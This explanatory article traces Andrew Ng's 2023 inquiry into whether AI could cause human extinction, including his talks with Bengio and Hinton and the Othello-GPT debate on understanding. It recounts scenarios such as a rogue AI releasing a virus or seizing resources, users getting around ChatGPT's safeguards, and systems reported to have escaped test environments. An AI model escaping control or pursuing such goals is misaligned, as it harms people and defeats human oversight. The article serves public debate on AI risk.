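# Andrew Ng's 2023 search for a plausible route from AI to human extinction

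## Who Andrew Ng is, and the extinction statement he was responding to

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist, teacher and entrepreneur in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. On 30 May 2023, more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Ng said publicly that he did not see how AI could cause human extinction, and he responded to the statement by setting out to ask people who thought it could. He has not changed his mind since. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was still using that label in September 2026.

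### Ng's career

Ng joined Stanford University's computer science faculty in 2002 and is now an adjunct professor there. His best-known research project, Google Brain, began in 2011 with him as its founding lead. According to NDTV's *The Boy Who Copied Code From A Book* (2026), it grew out of a conversation with the Google engineer Jeff Dean. Ng mentioned that his students were getting surprisingly strong results from neural networks, which are programs that consist of many simple linked units and learn by adjusting the strength of the links. Dean thought that if small networks worked, Google should build massive ones. Google Brain's researchers fed a large network millions of unlabeled YouTube videos, and it learned to recognize cats without being told what a cat was. The project helped bring deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), the technique behind ChatGPT, into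 the mainstream.

He is at least as well known for his teaching. More than 100,000 people took his 2011 online machine-learning class, according to Stanford HAI's *Andrew Ng*. In 2012 he and his Stanford colleague Daphne Koller founded Coursera, which offers university courses online. From 2014 to 2017 he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He then founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI systems, and the AI Fund, which Amazon (2024) described as a venture studio for new AI companies when it appointed him to its board. DeepLearning.AI also publishes The Batch, a newsletter that opens with a letter from Ng. He has argued about AI risk in some of these letters.

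People listened to Ng because of this background. In 2015, skeptics could still easily answer talk of human extinction by pointing out that it came from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who did not build AI systems for a living. By 2023 it came from people who did, and skeptics needed comparable credentials, like Ng's, to be taken seriously. Ng had even taught one of the signatories, Ian Goodfellow, who later co-wrote the standard textbook on deep learning.

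Ng also makes money when the AI industry grows. The AI Fund depends on new AI companies, and *Coursera backs Andrew Ng's new AI startup with $100m* (Dina, 2026) reported that Coursera put $100 million into LearnVector, his AI tutoring startup, in July 2026 for a third of the firm. His financial interests are relevant because motives became part of the dispute in October 2023, when he accused some large companies of stoking fear. These interests do not make his arguments wrong, and the executives who signed the statement also had large stakes in the industry.

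### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng had been fielding questions about killer robots since at least 27 February 2015, when Robohub (2015) listed his interview with the website Fusion, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. In it, he said he saw no "realistic path" from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turns evil. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars: colonists might one day face that problem, and might die of it, but nobody can do anything productive about it now.

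This was a claim about timing and the value of early work. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he had no idea how to work usefully on something so distant. He worried more about jobs, which he thought machines might take faster than industrialization had. The interviewer already had a counterexample in Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company to Google. Eight years later Hassabis signed the extinction statement.

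Ng repeated the line on stage in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). He also wrote it himself on Quora, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, adding that humans had not even landed on the planet yet.

Ng gave Harris (2015) his technical reason for thinking the danger was so far off, in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*. He said that almost all the value AI created at the time came from supervised learning, in which a system is trained on many pairs of an input X and an output Y until it can predict Y from X, such as whether an email is spam or where the people are in a picture. Ng called this a very narrow form of learning. Humans also discover things about the world without anyone supplying the Y, and computers had only rudimentary ways of doing that. In the Fusion interview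 he offered machine translation as evidence, because the systems had been trained on far more Chinese and English than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Human-level AI would therefore need significantly different algorithms.

Some of this has aged badly. In September 2015, Ng guessed that fear of superintelligence had perhaps just passed its peak, though he added that he might be wrong. The large language models that revived the fear, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from vast quantities of text that nobody has labeled. Predicting the next word is still a mapping from X to Y, but it turned out to be much less narrow than a spam filter's, since a single model can translate, write code and pass exams. Ng had named the main cause in the same interview, when he told Harris that progress came largely from more computing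 power and more data, which he compared to a rocket's engine and its fuel. He noted that this was an unpopular opinion among academics.

### The pause letter and the conversation with Yann LeCun

The fear returned strongly in the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Its concerns included propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us. More than 1,000 people, including Musk, signed it early on, and the institute's count has since passed 31,000. Fortune (2023) reported that Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter.

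He argued against the pause at length on 7 April, in an online event with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. DeepLearning.AI had advertised the event as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), and VentureBeat reported that thousands watched. There is an edited machine transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

Ng objected partly on practical grounds. He argued that companies and countries in fierce competition would not pause because of a letter, and that a law forcing them to pause would be even worse than a voluntary pause. He imagined that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would take fifty years, so a six-month pause would achieve little. It would also delay useful products in health care and education. He preferred more safety research, more auditing and transparency, and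 more public money for basic science.

Ng also argued that for AI to "escape", somebody would first have to build AGI, which would probably take decades. That AGI would then have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them. He thought this would remain implausible for decades, perhaps for centuries or longer.

He then contrasted AI with research that combines DNA from different organisms. Supporters of the pause liked to cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for such research. Ng thought those rules had been a good idea because the research could produce a new disease, the disease could escape the laboratory, and even the most powerful government cannot switch off a pathogen once it is loose. He called this "a plausible path to harm". He saw no such path for AI, and he pointed out that governments can make companies shut down their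 servers. Two months later he returned to this point and demanded that the other side show him a path.

LeCun also argued that an AI system would not dominate people unless it had a drive to do so. Humans have that drive because we are a social species, he said, but engineers can leave it out of AI systems and give them objectives that serve people. He thought most safety work was premature, comparing it to designing seatbelts for a car that does not exist yet.

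The shutdown argument is strong against the chatbots of 2023, but it assumes that somebody notices the trouble in time and that the system runs on servers a government can reach. The second assumption fits poorly with Ng's praise, in the same hour, for Meta's release of its LLaMA model, because switching off the developer's servers does not remove the copies of a model's trained parameters that other people hold. LeCun's argument depends on engineers being able to reliably give a very capable system the objectives they intend, an assumption his opponents reject outright. Nearly everything Ng said depends on AGI being decades away.

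Ng summed up his position the following week in the issue of The Batch headed *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage, Detecting Generated Text, Italy Bans ChatGPT*. He accepted that AI brings real problems, such as bias, unfairness, lost jobs and concentrated power. He argued that fear of "speculative risks" drew attention away from those problems and slowed useful work. He also considered this fear a form of hype, because it leads people to overestimate what AI can do. He conceded, with evident annoyance, that the "doomsayers" had told their story better than the optimists had.

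### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023, seven weeks after that conversation, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories were much more distinguished than the earlier doomsayers. The full statement reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." A short preamble discussed the difficulty of voicing such concerns in public.

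The heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did the two most prominent scientists on the list.

Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks. He had left Google that same month to speak more freely about the harms AI might do.

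Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. The Future of Life Institute had listed him first among the prominent signatories of the pause letter.

LeCun, the third winner, did not sign, and neither did any leader of Meta. The three men had shared a prize for the same body of work and now disagreed in public about where it might lead. Part of the disagreement was over timing. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* quoted Hinton as saying that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or further, and that he obviously no longer thought so. Ng's view in April was close to the one Hinton had given up. He had talked of another 30 or 50 years of progress before AGI might arrive.

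The statement deliberately left out how AI would cause extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the short text was meant to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks and about what to do. He said a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". Roose observed that researchers who expected large disruptions sometimes did not explain how those disruptions would happen.

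The statement's brevity helped it politically. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. But the argument was incomplete, because readers could learn from the statement that Hinton and Altman were worried, but not what either expected to go wrong. The notes to the pause letter cite several longer arguments, and a week after the statement, the Center's own newsletter sketched one in which competition between companies favors AI systems that push people aside. Signing the 22 words didn't mean endorsing any of these arguments, so somebody would have to ask the signatories what they believed.

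Other critics were less charitable about the silence. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, such as data theft and wasteful energy use. Ng had recommended her line-by-line attack on the pause letter to his readers. Goudarzi (2023), who quoted Bender in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why people with such grave fears kept releasing the technology.

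### Extinction, catastrophe, misalignment and misuse

People who argue about "AI risk" often mean different things by it. Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Existential risk covers extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, which most or all of humanity may survive. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be among the worst events in history, but about seven billion people would survive it.

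The terms "extinction", "existential threat" and "catastrophe" are easily confused. The signatories wrote of extinction, while Roose's report on the same day opened with an "existential threat". Even the statement places extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war, most versions of which would leave survivors. The three claims need different evidence. An argument that AI could help to kill a hundred million people falls well short of showing that it could kill everybody. Ng asked about extinction, the narrowest of the three claims and the hardest to establish, so even a good answer from him would not change the chance of a catastrophe.

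A second distinction is between misuse and misaligned AI as sources of danger. Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI for it, as when a terrorist gets a language model's help with a pathogen. Misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and a misaligned system that acts outside human control is a rogue AI. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks partly separated the two by listing malicious use among the immediate risks and speaking separately of future AIs that could threaten human existence. The two can overlap. For example, somebody could order a very capable system to wipe out humanity, which would start as misuse and might soon look a lot like rogue AI.

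Before June 2023, Ng had argued almost entirely against rogue AI scenarios, in which software turns evil or an AGI escapes and outwits us all. LeCun's point that AI lacks a drive to dominate was aimed at the same scenarios. It doesn't address the danger of a person who already has that drive and wants a tool. Ng had also granted, in his contrast with Asilomar, that an escaped pathogen had a plausible path to harm.

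## June 2023: the public question and the conversations that followed

On Monday 5 June 2023, six days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Ng posted a short video on Twitter. He said he wanted a real conversation about whether AI might cause human extinction, but did not understand how it would. He said he respected many of the signatories and planned to contact some who might have a thoughtful answer. He also asked the public whom else he should talk to.

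An expert who says "I don't get it" may be asking for an explanation or politely suggesting that none exists. Ng probably meant a bit of both, but the press took him to mean the second. Fox Business headlined its report *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*, although in the video he said that he was struggling to see one. Ng had been dismissing the idea in public for eight years, but he now talked to people who disagreed with him.

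### The letter to his readers

Ng explained his view at more length that week in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter in The Batch. He acknowledged the same problems as in April, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, and added inaccurate outputs. He thought AI's benefits far outweighed these problems, since it was already improving health care and education and making cars safer and food cheaper. He wrote that he could not understand how AI would cause human extinction, though he did not claim to have shown that it was impossible. He relied mostly on four other people for the case against worrying about extinction.

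Chris Manning, a Stanford professor who studies how computers process language, had said that a large, quiet majority of the AI community was busy building useful software and did not share the views of a loud AI safety crowd. He may well have been right about the numbers. But people can be busy building software without having examined the question, and we learn little about their reasons by counting them.

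Ng also cited Bender's charge that talk of doom is a distraction, and an Atlantic article in which the journalist Matteo Wong called it a decoy. He added that if regulators spend their time stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which he said no nuclear power had publicly considered, they have less time for laws on privacy, transparency and antitrust, which tech companies would find less convenient. In October he turned this remark into an open accusation. The worry about how governments spend their time is reasonable, but it does not bear on whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

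Only Marc Andreessen's argument bears on how likely extinction is. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had just published an essay on the benefits of AI. Ng disagreed with him on some points, above all on jobs, but liked his observation that every new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. People once feared that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Ng recalled that Musk, Bill Gates and Hawking had warned of existential risk about ten years earlier, when deep learning took off, and the new wave of fear felt similar to him.

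A history of false alarms should make people somewhat more skeptical of the next one. But Ng took his examples from a website that collects old fears that now look silly. A collection of early warnings about asbestos or leaded gasoline would suggest the opposite lesson. The main difference, which Ng noticed himself, is that prominent scientists shared the fear this time, whereas the people who worried about elevators generally had not invented them.

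He ended by writing that he had an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, especially because he thought highly of some of the people who disagreed with him. He was already speaking with a few of them, and he promised to report back.

### Offers to explain

People who took the risk seriously were mostly glad that Ng had asked. Lang (2023) relayed his request the same day in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI* and suggested that somebody find a way to reach Ng. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people had been writing about AI risk for years.

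One commenter there thought that plenty of people could do the job but that it would be a mess if they all tried at once. The commenter proposed Rob Miles, who makes videos that explain AI safety; Paul Christiano, who used to lead a safety team at OpenAI; and Bengio. The commenter was less hopeful about Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, assuming that he would already have persuaded Ng if he were the right person to do it. The same probably went for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for about two decades.

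The commenter also suggested starting the conversation with somebody who tells a capable AI system to destroy humanity, then moving to somebody who tells it to help humanity and gets a disaster anyway. The idea that a harmless-sounding task such as running an ad campaign might end badly would come last, and with most people it would not come up at all. This was good advice for talking to Ng in particular, since he had hardly touched on misuse so far.

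Yudkowsky volunteered anyway and asked Ng which kinds of thoughts to address first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also volunteered, offering in *AI #15*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, to talk in almost any form, public or private. There is no public sign that Ng took up either offer.

Mowshowitz welcomed Ng's question partly because Ng asked it politely. He also quoted the writer Mike Solana, who asked much the same question, how exactly AI might destroy the world, but thought that nearly everybody who claimed to be worried was lying. Mowshowitz complained that the worried were trying to convey one very important sentence and that people like Solana responded by calling them liars. By comparison, he was happy to count Ng's approach as real inquiry.

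The same newsletter includes a test from Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, for who bears the burden of proof. She wrote that you may place it on other people if they are trying to convince you of something, you are not trying to convince them of the opposite, and they demand that you supply evidence against it. By this test, Ng could leave the burden with the signatories while he was only asking questions, but he took on some of it when he told his readers that the fear resembled earlier moral panics. Mowshowitz thought the right default also depends on context, and that at key points in making AI safe, people should assume a system is dangerous until proven otherwise. Ng started from the opposite assumption, and much of the later argument is about which of them is right.

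### What is known of the talk with Bengio

Ng spoke within days to Bengio, who had already set out his reasoning in an essay, "How Rogue AIs May Arise".

There is little evidence of what Bengio and Ng said. The best is in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published later that June. Critch and Russell wrote that Bengio and Ng had together called for a better articulation of concrete risks, including extinction. Their reference list cites an untitled video statement in which the two men ask for concrete cases of harm and extinction. Mowshowitz also wrote in *AI #15* that Bengio and Ng were doing "concrete threat modeling", though this may only be his description of the same appeal.

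No transcript of that video has turned up, nor has an account of the conversation by either man. We know that they talked, that they made a joint statement on video and that both wanted concrete cases, but not what Bengio told Ng about extinction or how Ng answered. Ng later judged the arguments he had heard to be vague, and nobody can check that judgment against Bengio's side of the conversation.

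Even so, the joint statement was a concession by Bengio. He had signed an earlier statement that left out how extinction would happen, and about a week later he joined Ng, its best-known skeptic after LeCun, in asking people to fill in the details. The two men met on a panel at Davos in 2025. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) noted moments of tension there between speakers who wanted to speed up AI and speakers who wanted more caution.

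Ng had written that he was speaking with "a few people", without naming them. Bengio and Hinton are the only participants in these June conversations who have been identified.

### The conversation with Hinton

The talk with Hinton is better documented. Ng posted about it on Twitter around 11 June and later gave his readers a link to the video. The fullest written account is Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*. The article doesn't always make clear who is speaking, but its long first-person passages on understanding match what Hinton has argued elsewhere.

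Judging by this account, they talked less about how AI might kill everyone than about why researchers disagree and what to do about it. Both men thought AI researchers needed a consensus like the one climate scientists have reached about global warming. Hinton's reason was that policymakers will ask researchers for technical opinions, and as long as researchers are split into factions, anybody with an agenda can pick the opinion that suits it. He hoped researchers could agree on the main threats, or at least on some of them and how urgent they were, though he did not expect agreement on everything.

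Consensus is harder to reach on AI risk than on climate change. Climate scientists agree largely because they have measured a rise in temperature and can explain it with well-tested physics. AI researchers have no past human extinctions to measure, and would have to agree on a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet. The two men also may not have had the same consensus in mind, since Ng had just told his readers about Manning's quiet majority, which was not worried.

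Ng was not among the researchers who later wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Bengio, Hinton and 22 others called it a "short consensus paper" and warned of large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares name LeCun and Ng as experts on the other side and argue that such disagreement is a sign of an immature technical field. That seems right, but the field's immaturity should also make us less confident in the estimate they cite from Hinton, who puts the odds that AI kills us all above 50 percent.

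Hinton and Ng thought that one dispute in particular stood in the way of agreement. Some researchers believe that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard understand what they are saying, while others think that they are only statistical constructs. The dispute bears on extinction because a program with a working model of the world might foresee the effects of its actions and outwit people, while a program that only reproduces patterns of words could not foresee those effects and is hard to imagine outwitting anybody. Researchers who disagree about which kind of program they have built will probably disagree about the danger too.

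Hinton granted that statistics play a crucial role in language models, but he thought that people who consider these models to be *only* statistics tend to imagine a program that counts how often words occur together. To continue the sentence "She left the ice cream on the dashboard in July, and by noon it had", such a program would look up which words had followed that string before and find nothing, because probably nobody had ever written it. A language model instead turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which represents features of the word that the model has learned from other text. These features then interact, layer by layer, so that those of ice cream, July and dashboard affect one another. From the result the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and "melted" should rank near the top. Hinton held that forming features and letting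 them interact in this way *is* understanding, and that our brains do something similar.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks language models look up phrases in a giant table, but someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness, or some experience of actual ice cream, can accept every step and still reject the conclusion. Hinton offered it as a personal view that he would still have to persuade his colleagues of. He had not persuaded them all by October 2024, when Fortune (2024) listed it among his more controversial opinions.

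### Othello-GPT and Ng's view of understanding

Ng was persuaded, if he wasn't already. In August he published a letter called *Does AI Understand the World?* He explained that he had always avoided the question because scientists have no agreed test for telling real understanding from the appearance of it, which makes it a matter of philosophy. With this caveat, he was comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent. His main evidence was an experiment with a model called Othello-GPT.

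In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they trap. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data included neither the rules nor any description of the board. After training on 20 million random but legal games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers retrained it without any games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

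The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to identify from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with roughly 26% with an untrained model. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its internal activity until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. The model's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not shifted. The method worked even on boards that no legal game can produce.

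Ng's letter mentioned only the probe, but the alterations are better evidence, because a probe can find information that a model contains but never uses. Later studies have also supported the result. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the model's record of the board was simpler than Li and colleagues had thought, provided the probe was used to identify which discs belong to the player whose turn it is instead of which are black. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

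A list of moves completely determines the position on an Othello board, whereas the text on the internet is a partial, contradictory and often false description of the world. Li and colleagues left open whether their result would carry over to models trained on ordinary language, but Ng wrote that he had "little doubt" that it would. He pointed out that a model trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages, which he found very hard to explain unless the model understands something.

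He also addressed the best-known philosophical objection, which John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook so well that people outside mistake the written replies for those of a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position and understands nothing. Ng described the person as translating Chinese into English, which differs from Searle's version. He gave the usual answer, that the person may not understand Chinese but the whole system of person, rulebook and paper does. No single neuron in his brain understands machine learning, he wrote, but he hoped that all of them together did.

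### Agreement about the models, disagreement about extinction

In the same letter, Ng reported that he and Hinton had agreed that language models understand the world. Hinton had expected agreement on this question to bring researchers closer together on the risks, but he still feared extinction and Ng still saw no way for it to happen.

Other people's views suggest that this was not a quirk of the two men. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, disagrees with Ng about both understanding and risk. He wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he does not think neural networks understand the world and that he probably thinks AGI is further off than Hinton does, but that both of them are deeply worried about AI. Bender helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, which Ng quoted in order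 to disagree with it. She rejects the idea that the models understand, and she regards talk of extinction as a distraction. So whether people think ChatGPT understands anything is a poor guide to whether they fear its successors.

Ng could no longer argue, as he had in 2015, that the learning behind these systems was very narrow if he now believed that it had given them some understanding of the world. He could still argue that AGI was decades away and that people would keep control of it.

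Hinton disagreed with both and drew further conclusions from the same technology. Fortune quoted him as saying in 2023 that when one model learns something, all the others can know it, whereas teaching another person quantum mechanics is a long and painful process. Ng could accept this as a fact about software and still deny that it leads to disaster. Bengio asked that year how generally rational colleagues who share humanist values could disagree so strongly. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he looked for part of the answer in psychology and called for more humility. Psychology may explain some of the disagreement, but it applies to worried and unworried researchers alike and cannot show which of them is right. Three years later, Hinton and Ng shared a stage in Las Vegas. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng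 converge and diverge*, reported that Hinton was alarmed by AI systems that had escaped their test environments, while Ng objected to the story that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over the world.

### The resource curse

Ng described a long-term fear of his own in another letter later in June 2023, *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. The fear grew out of one of the harms he had already acknowledged, the concentration of power.

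Countries rich in oil or other natural resources can become less democratic than similar countries without them, a pattern known as the resource curse. Ng gave the example of an oil state's ruler, who can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil, sell it and pay security forces with the money. The ruler does not need most of the population's work, and so has little reason to educate them, keep them safe or respect their rights. Ng worried that AI might make many more people unnecessary to those in power. If AI systems can do most people's work better and more cheaply in a few decades, and only a few people have access to them, the powerful will have less reason to take care of everybody else. He thought the danger was greatest in countries that are already not very democratic.

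Andreessen answered that companies want as many customers as possible. Tesla built a good car and now has every incentive to sell it to everyone, he said, and AI companies will do the same. Ng replied that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to buy one. If AI leaves people unable to do work worth even the minimum wage, which he put at around $15 an hour in many parts of the US, he argued that nobody has a commercial reason to sell them anything.

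Ng said he was not sure what to do. His best suggestion was to make AI tools cheaper and to teach as many people as possible to use them, which is also what his companies do. This only partly addresses the problem he had described. Training helps as long as a person with an AI system produces more than the system does alone, but in the scenario that worried him, the person no longer adds anything.

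Like the arguments he found so hard to follow, Ng's argument concerns systems that do not exist yet, and nobody can test it now. He evidently found it more realistic because people can see the same mechanism at work in oil states today. It is also a more serious fear than his tone elsewhere suggests. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as a catastrophic harm, alongside outcomes in which a large fraction of humanity dies. By that definition, Ng had himself described a catastrophic risk from AI, at most a few weeks after asking how AI could lead to extinction.

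In Ng's story people lose their rights but survive. One of the stories in Critch and Russell's *TASRA* begins in much the same way, with an economy of automated companies that no longer need people as workers or customers, but these companies go on to use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

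## The routes proposed in 2023, and why Ng called them vague

Ng spent months in 2023 asking people who worried about extinction how they thought AI could cause it. That October, he gave two examples of their answers in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, the letter that opened the Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch. Someone with bad intentions might use AI to create a bioweapon, or an AI system might inadvertently drive humans to extinction, as humans have unknowingly done to other species.

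Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen." He wrote that he could not prove that AI would never wipe us out, but that he also could not prove that radio waves from Earth would never lead aliens to find us and do the same.

Ng's answer was short, given that he had been asking for five months. He did not name anybody he had talked to or go through any argument step by step. He spent most of the letter on the harm he thought the fear was doing. High school students taking courses from Kira Learning, a company in his AI Fund's portfolio, had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might end humanity, and they did not want to be part of that. He believed many worried people were sincere, but he accused others of having money to gain from fear.

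Readers could not tell from the letter whether the arguments were as thin as Ng claimed. But they could look up what the most prominent worriers had published by then, and some steps in those arguments are much vaguer than others.

### Bengio's essay on rogue AI

About a week before the extinction statement, Bengio set out his case in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, perhaps endangering the whole species.

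The chain begins with the hypothesis that machines can match human intelligence, because brains are biological machines and a computer should be able to use the same principles once we understand them. Bengio added that a computer with our learning abilities would generally surpass us because, unlike a brain, it can read the whole internet and run many copies of itself that pool what they learn. To show that pooling works, he cited a 2012 paper, co-written by Ng, on training a single neural network across many machines.

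If both hypotheses hold, people could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own, since engineers already train weaker systems to pursue goals with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Such a system could be rogue unless its goals guaranteed humanity's well-being. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, so once people can build a superintelligent AI, they could also build a rogue one.

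Each claim follows fairly well from the ones before it, but they are all claims about what could happen. Bengio twice imagined a critic objecting that "could" does not mean "will", and both times he agreed before explaining why he worried anyway. Ng's three-word summary is fair to this part of the essay.

Bengio was more specific about how such a system might come to exist and turn on us. His simplest route starts with a person who wants to kill as many people as possible. Such people are rare and usually lack the means, but a public recipe for a rogue AI would change that, without requiring the huge capital and expertise needed for a nuclear weapon. He doubted that safeguards would be enough, because users had gotten around ChatGPT's within a few months. He thought this route alone justified a massive investment in prevention.

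Other routes don't require anyone to intend harm. In one example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that decimates the population, because people are the main obstacle and its instructions didn't make clear enough what counts as harm. In another, a system takes over most of the planet to gain computing power. Bengio also argued that competition between companies and between armies would favor more autonomous AI systems, whether or not anyone had made them safe.

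Bengio used corporations to show how a small error in a goal can do great harm. Society wants companies to supply useful things without hurting anyone, but it cannot write that as a rule they can follow, so it settles for something like "maximize profit while respecting laws." Companies then look for loopholes and lobby to change the laws, and they get better at both as they become more powerful. Bengio asked readers to imagine a corporation that is smarter than any we have and needs no people to run it. The comparison makes misalignment easy to understand, but it is weak evidence that AI could cause extinction. Corporations have existed for centuries without wiping out humanity, so the danger has to come from the imagined corporation's greater intelligence and its ability to run without people.

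Almost all of these routes leave out how a dangerous system would cause a catastrophe. Bengio explained why somebody might build such a system and why it might act against us, but he mostly assumed that it would then succeed. For example, he thought that if such systems found serious weaknesses in computer security, they could "clearly achieve catastrophic outcomes." He acknowledged that it was unclear how such catastrophes could happen, and that nobody knew how severe the harm from a misaligned system would be.

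### Four questions that multiply to a risk

Bengio published his FAQ on catastrophic risks on 24 June, a few weeks after his talk with Ng. He wrote that he would really like somebody to convince him not to worry. Instead of asking readers how likely a catastrophe was, he asked them how likely they found four statements:

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
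- B: If A is true, somebody will deliberately give such a system a goal that would be catastrophic if the system achieved it.
- C: If A is true, somebody will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: If A is true and B or C happens, existing defenses will protect us from catastrophe.

All four statements assume that governments do not change the relevant rules. The chance of a catastrophe is then roughly

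P(catastrophe) = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Suppose a reader gives A a probability of 50%, B 90%, C 80% and D 90%. The chance of B or C is then 98%, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.1, or about 5%. A reader who agrees about A, B and C but gives the defenses a 99.9% chance of holding gets about 0.05%, a hundred times lower.

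This format suits a disagreement because a skeptic can point to the statement he rejects. In April, Ng would have pointed to A, since he thought AGI was decades away. Bengio was 95% confident that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and he said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had brought his estimate down from a range of 20 to 100 years. But the formula does not give a chance of extinction, because Bengio's catastrophes include severe damage to democracy, so a reader could accept every number and still expect humanity to survive.

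### Defenders with AI of their own

Critics had already attacked the reasoning behind D. When the Center for AI Safety summarized Bengio's essay in its newsletter, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do the most good they can, replied that the argument lacked some key steps. By the time anybody can build a superhuman rogue AI, other people will presumably have superhuman or nearly superhuman AI, so the rogue AI would have to defeat both humanity and its AI systems. The reader had found this to be the most common objection among skeptics who accept that AGI is possible.

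LeCun said much the same in an interview with The Hub, shortly before he debated Bengio in Toronto on 22 June 2023. He said bad people may get powerful AI, but good people far outnumber them and have more money, so their AI will be more powerful. He pointed out that social media companies already rely on AI to take down terrorist propaganda.

His debating partner, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, thought the bad-actor scenario was the only plausible one. But she doubted that AI would give such a person unprecedented power to destroy humanity, because the plot would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology.

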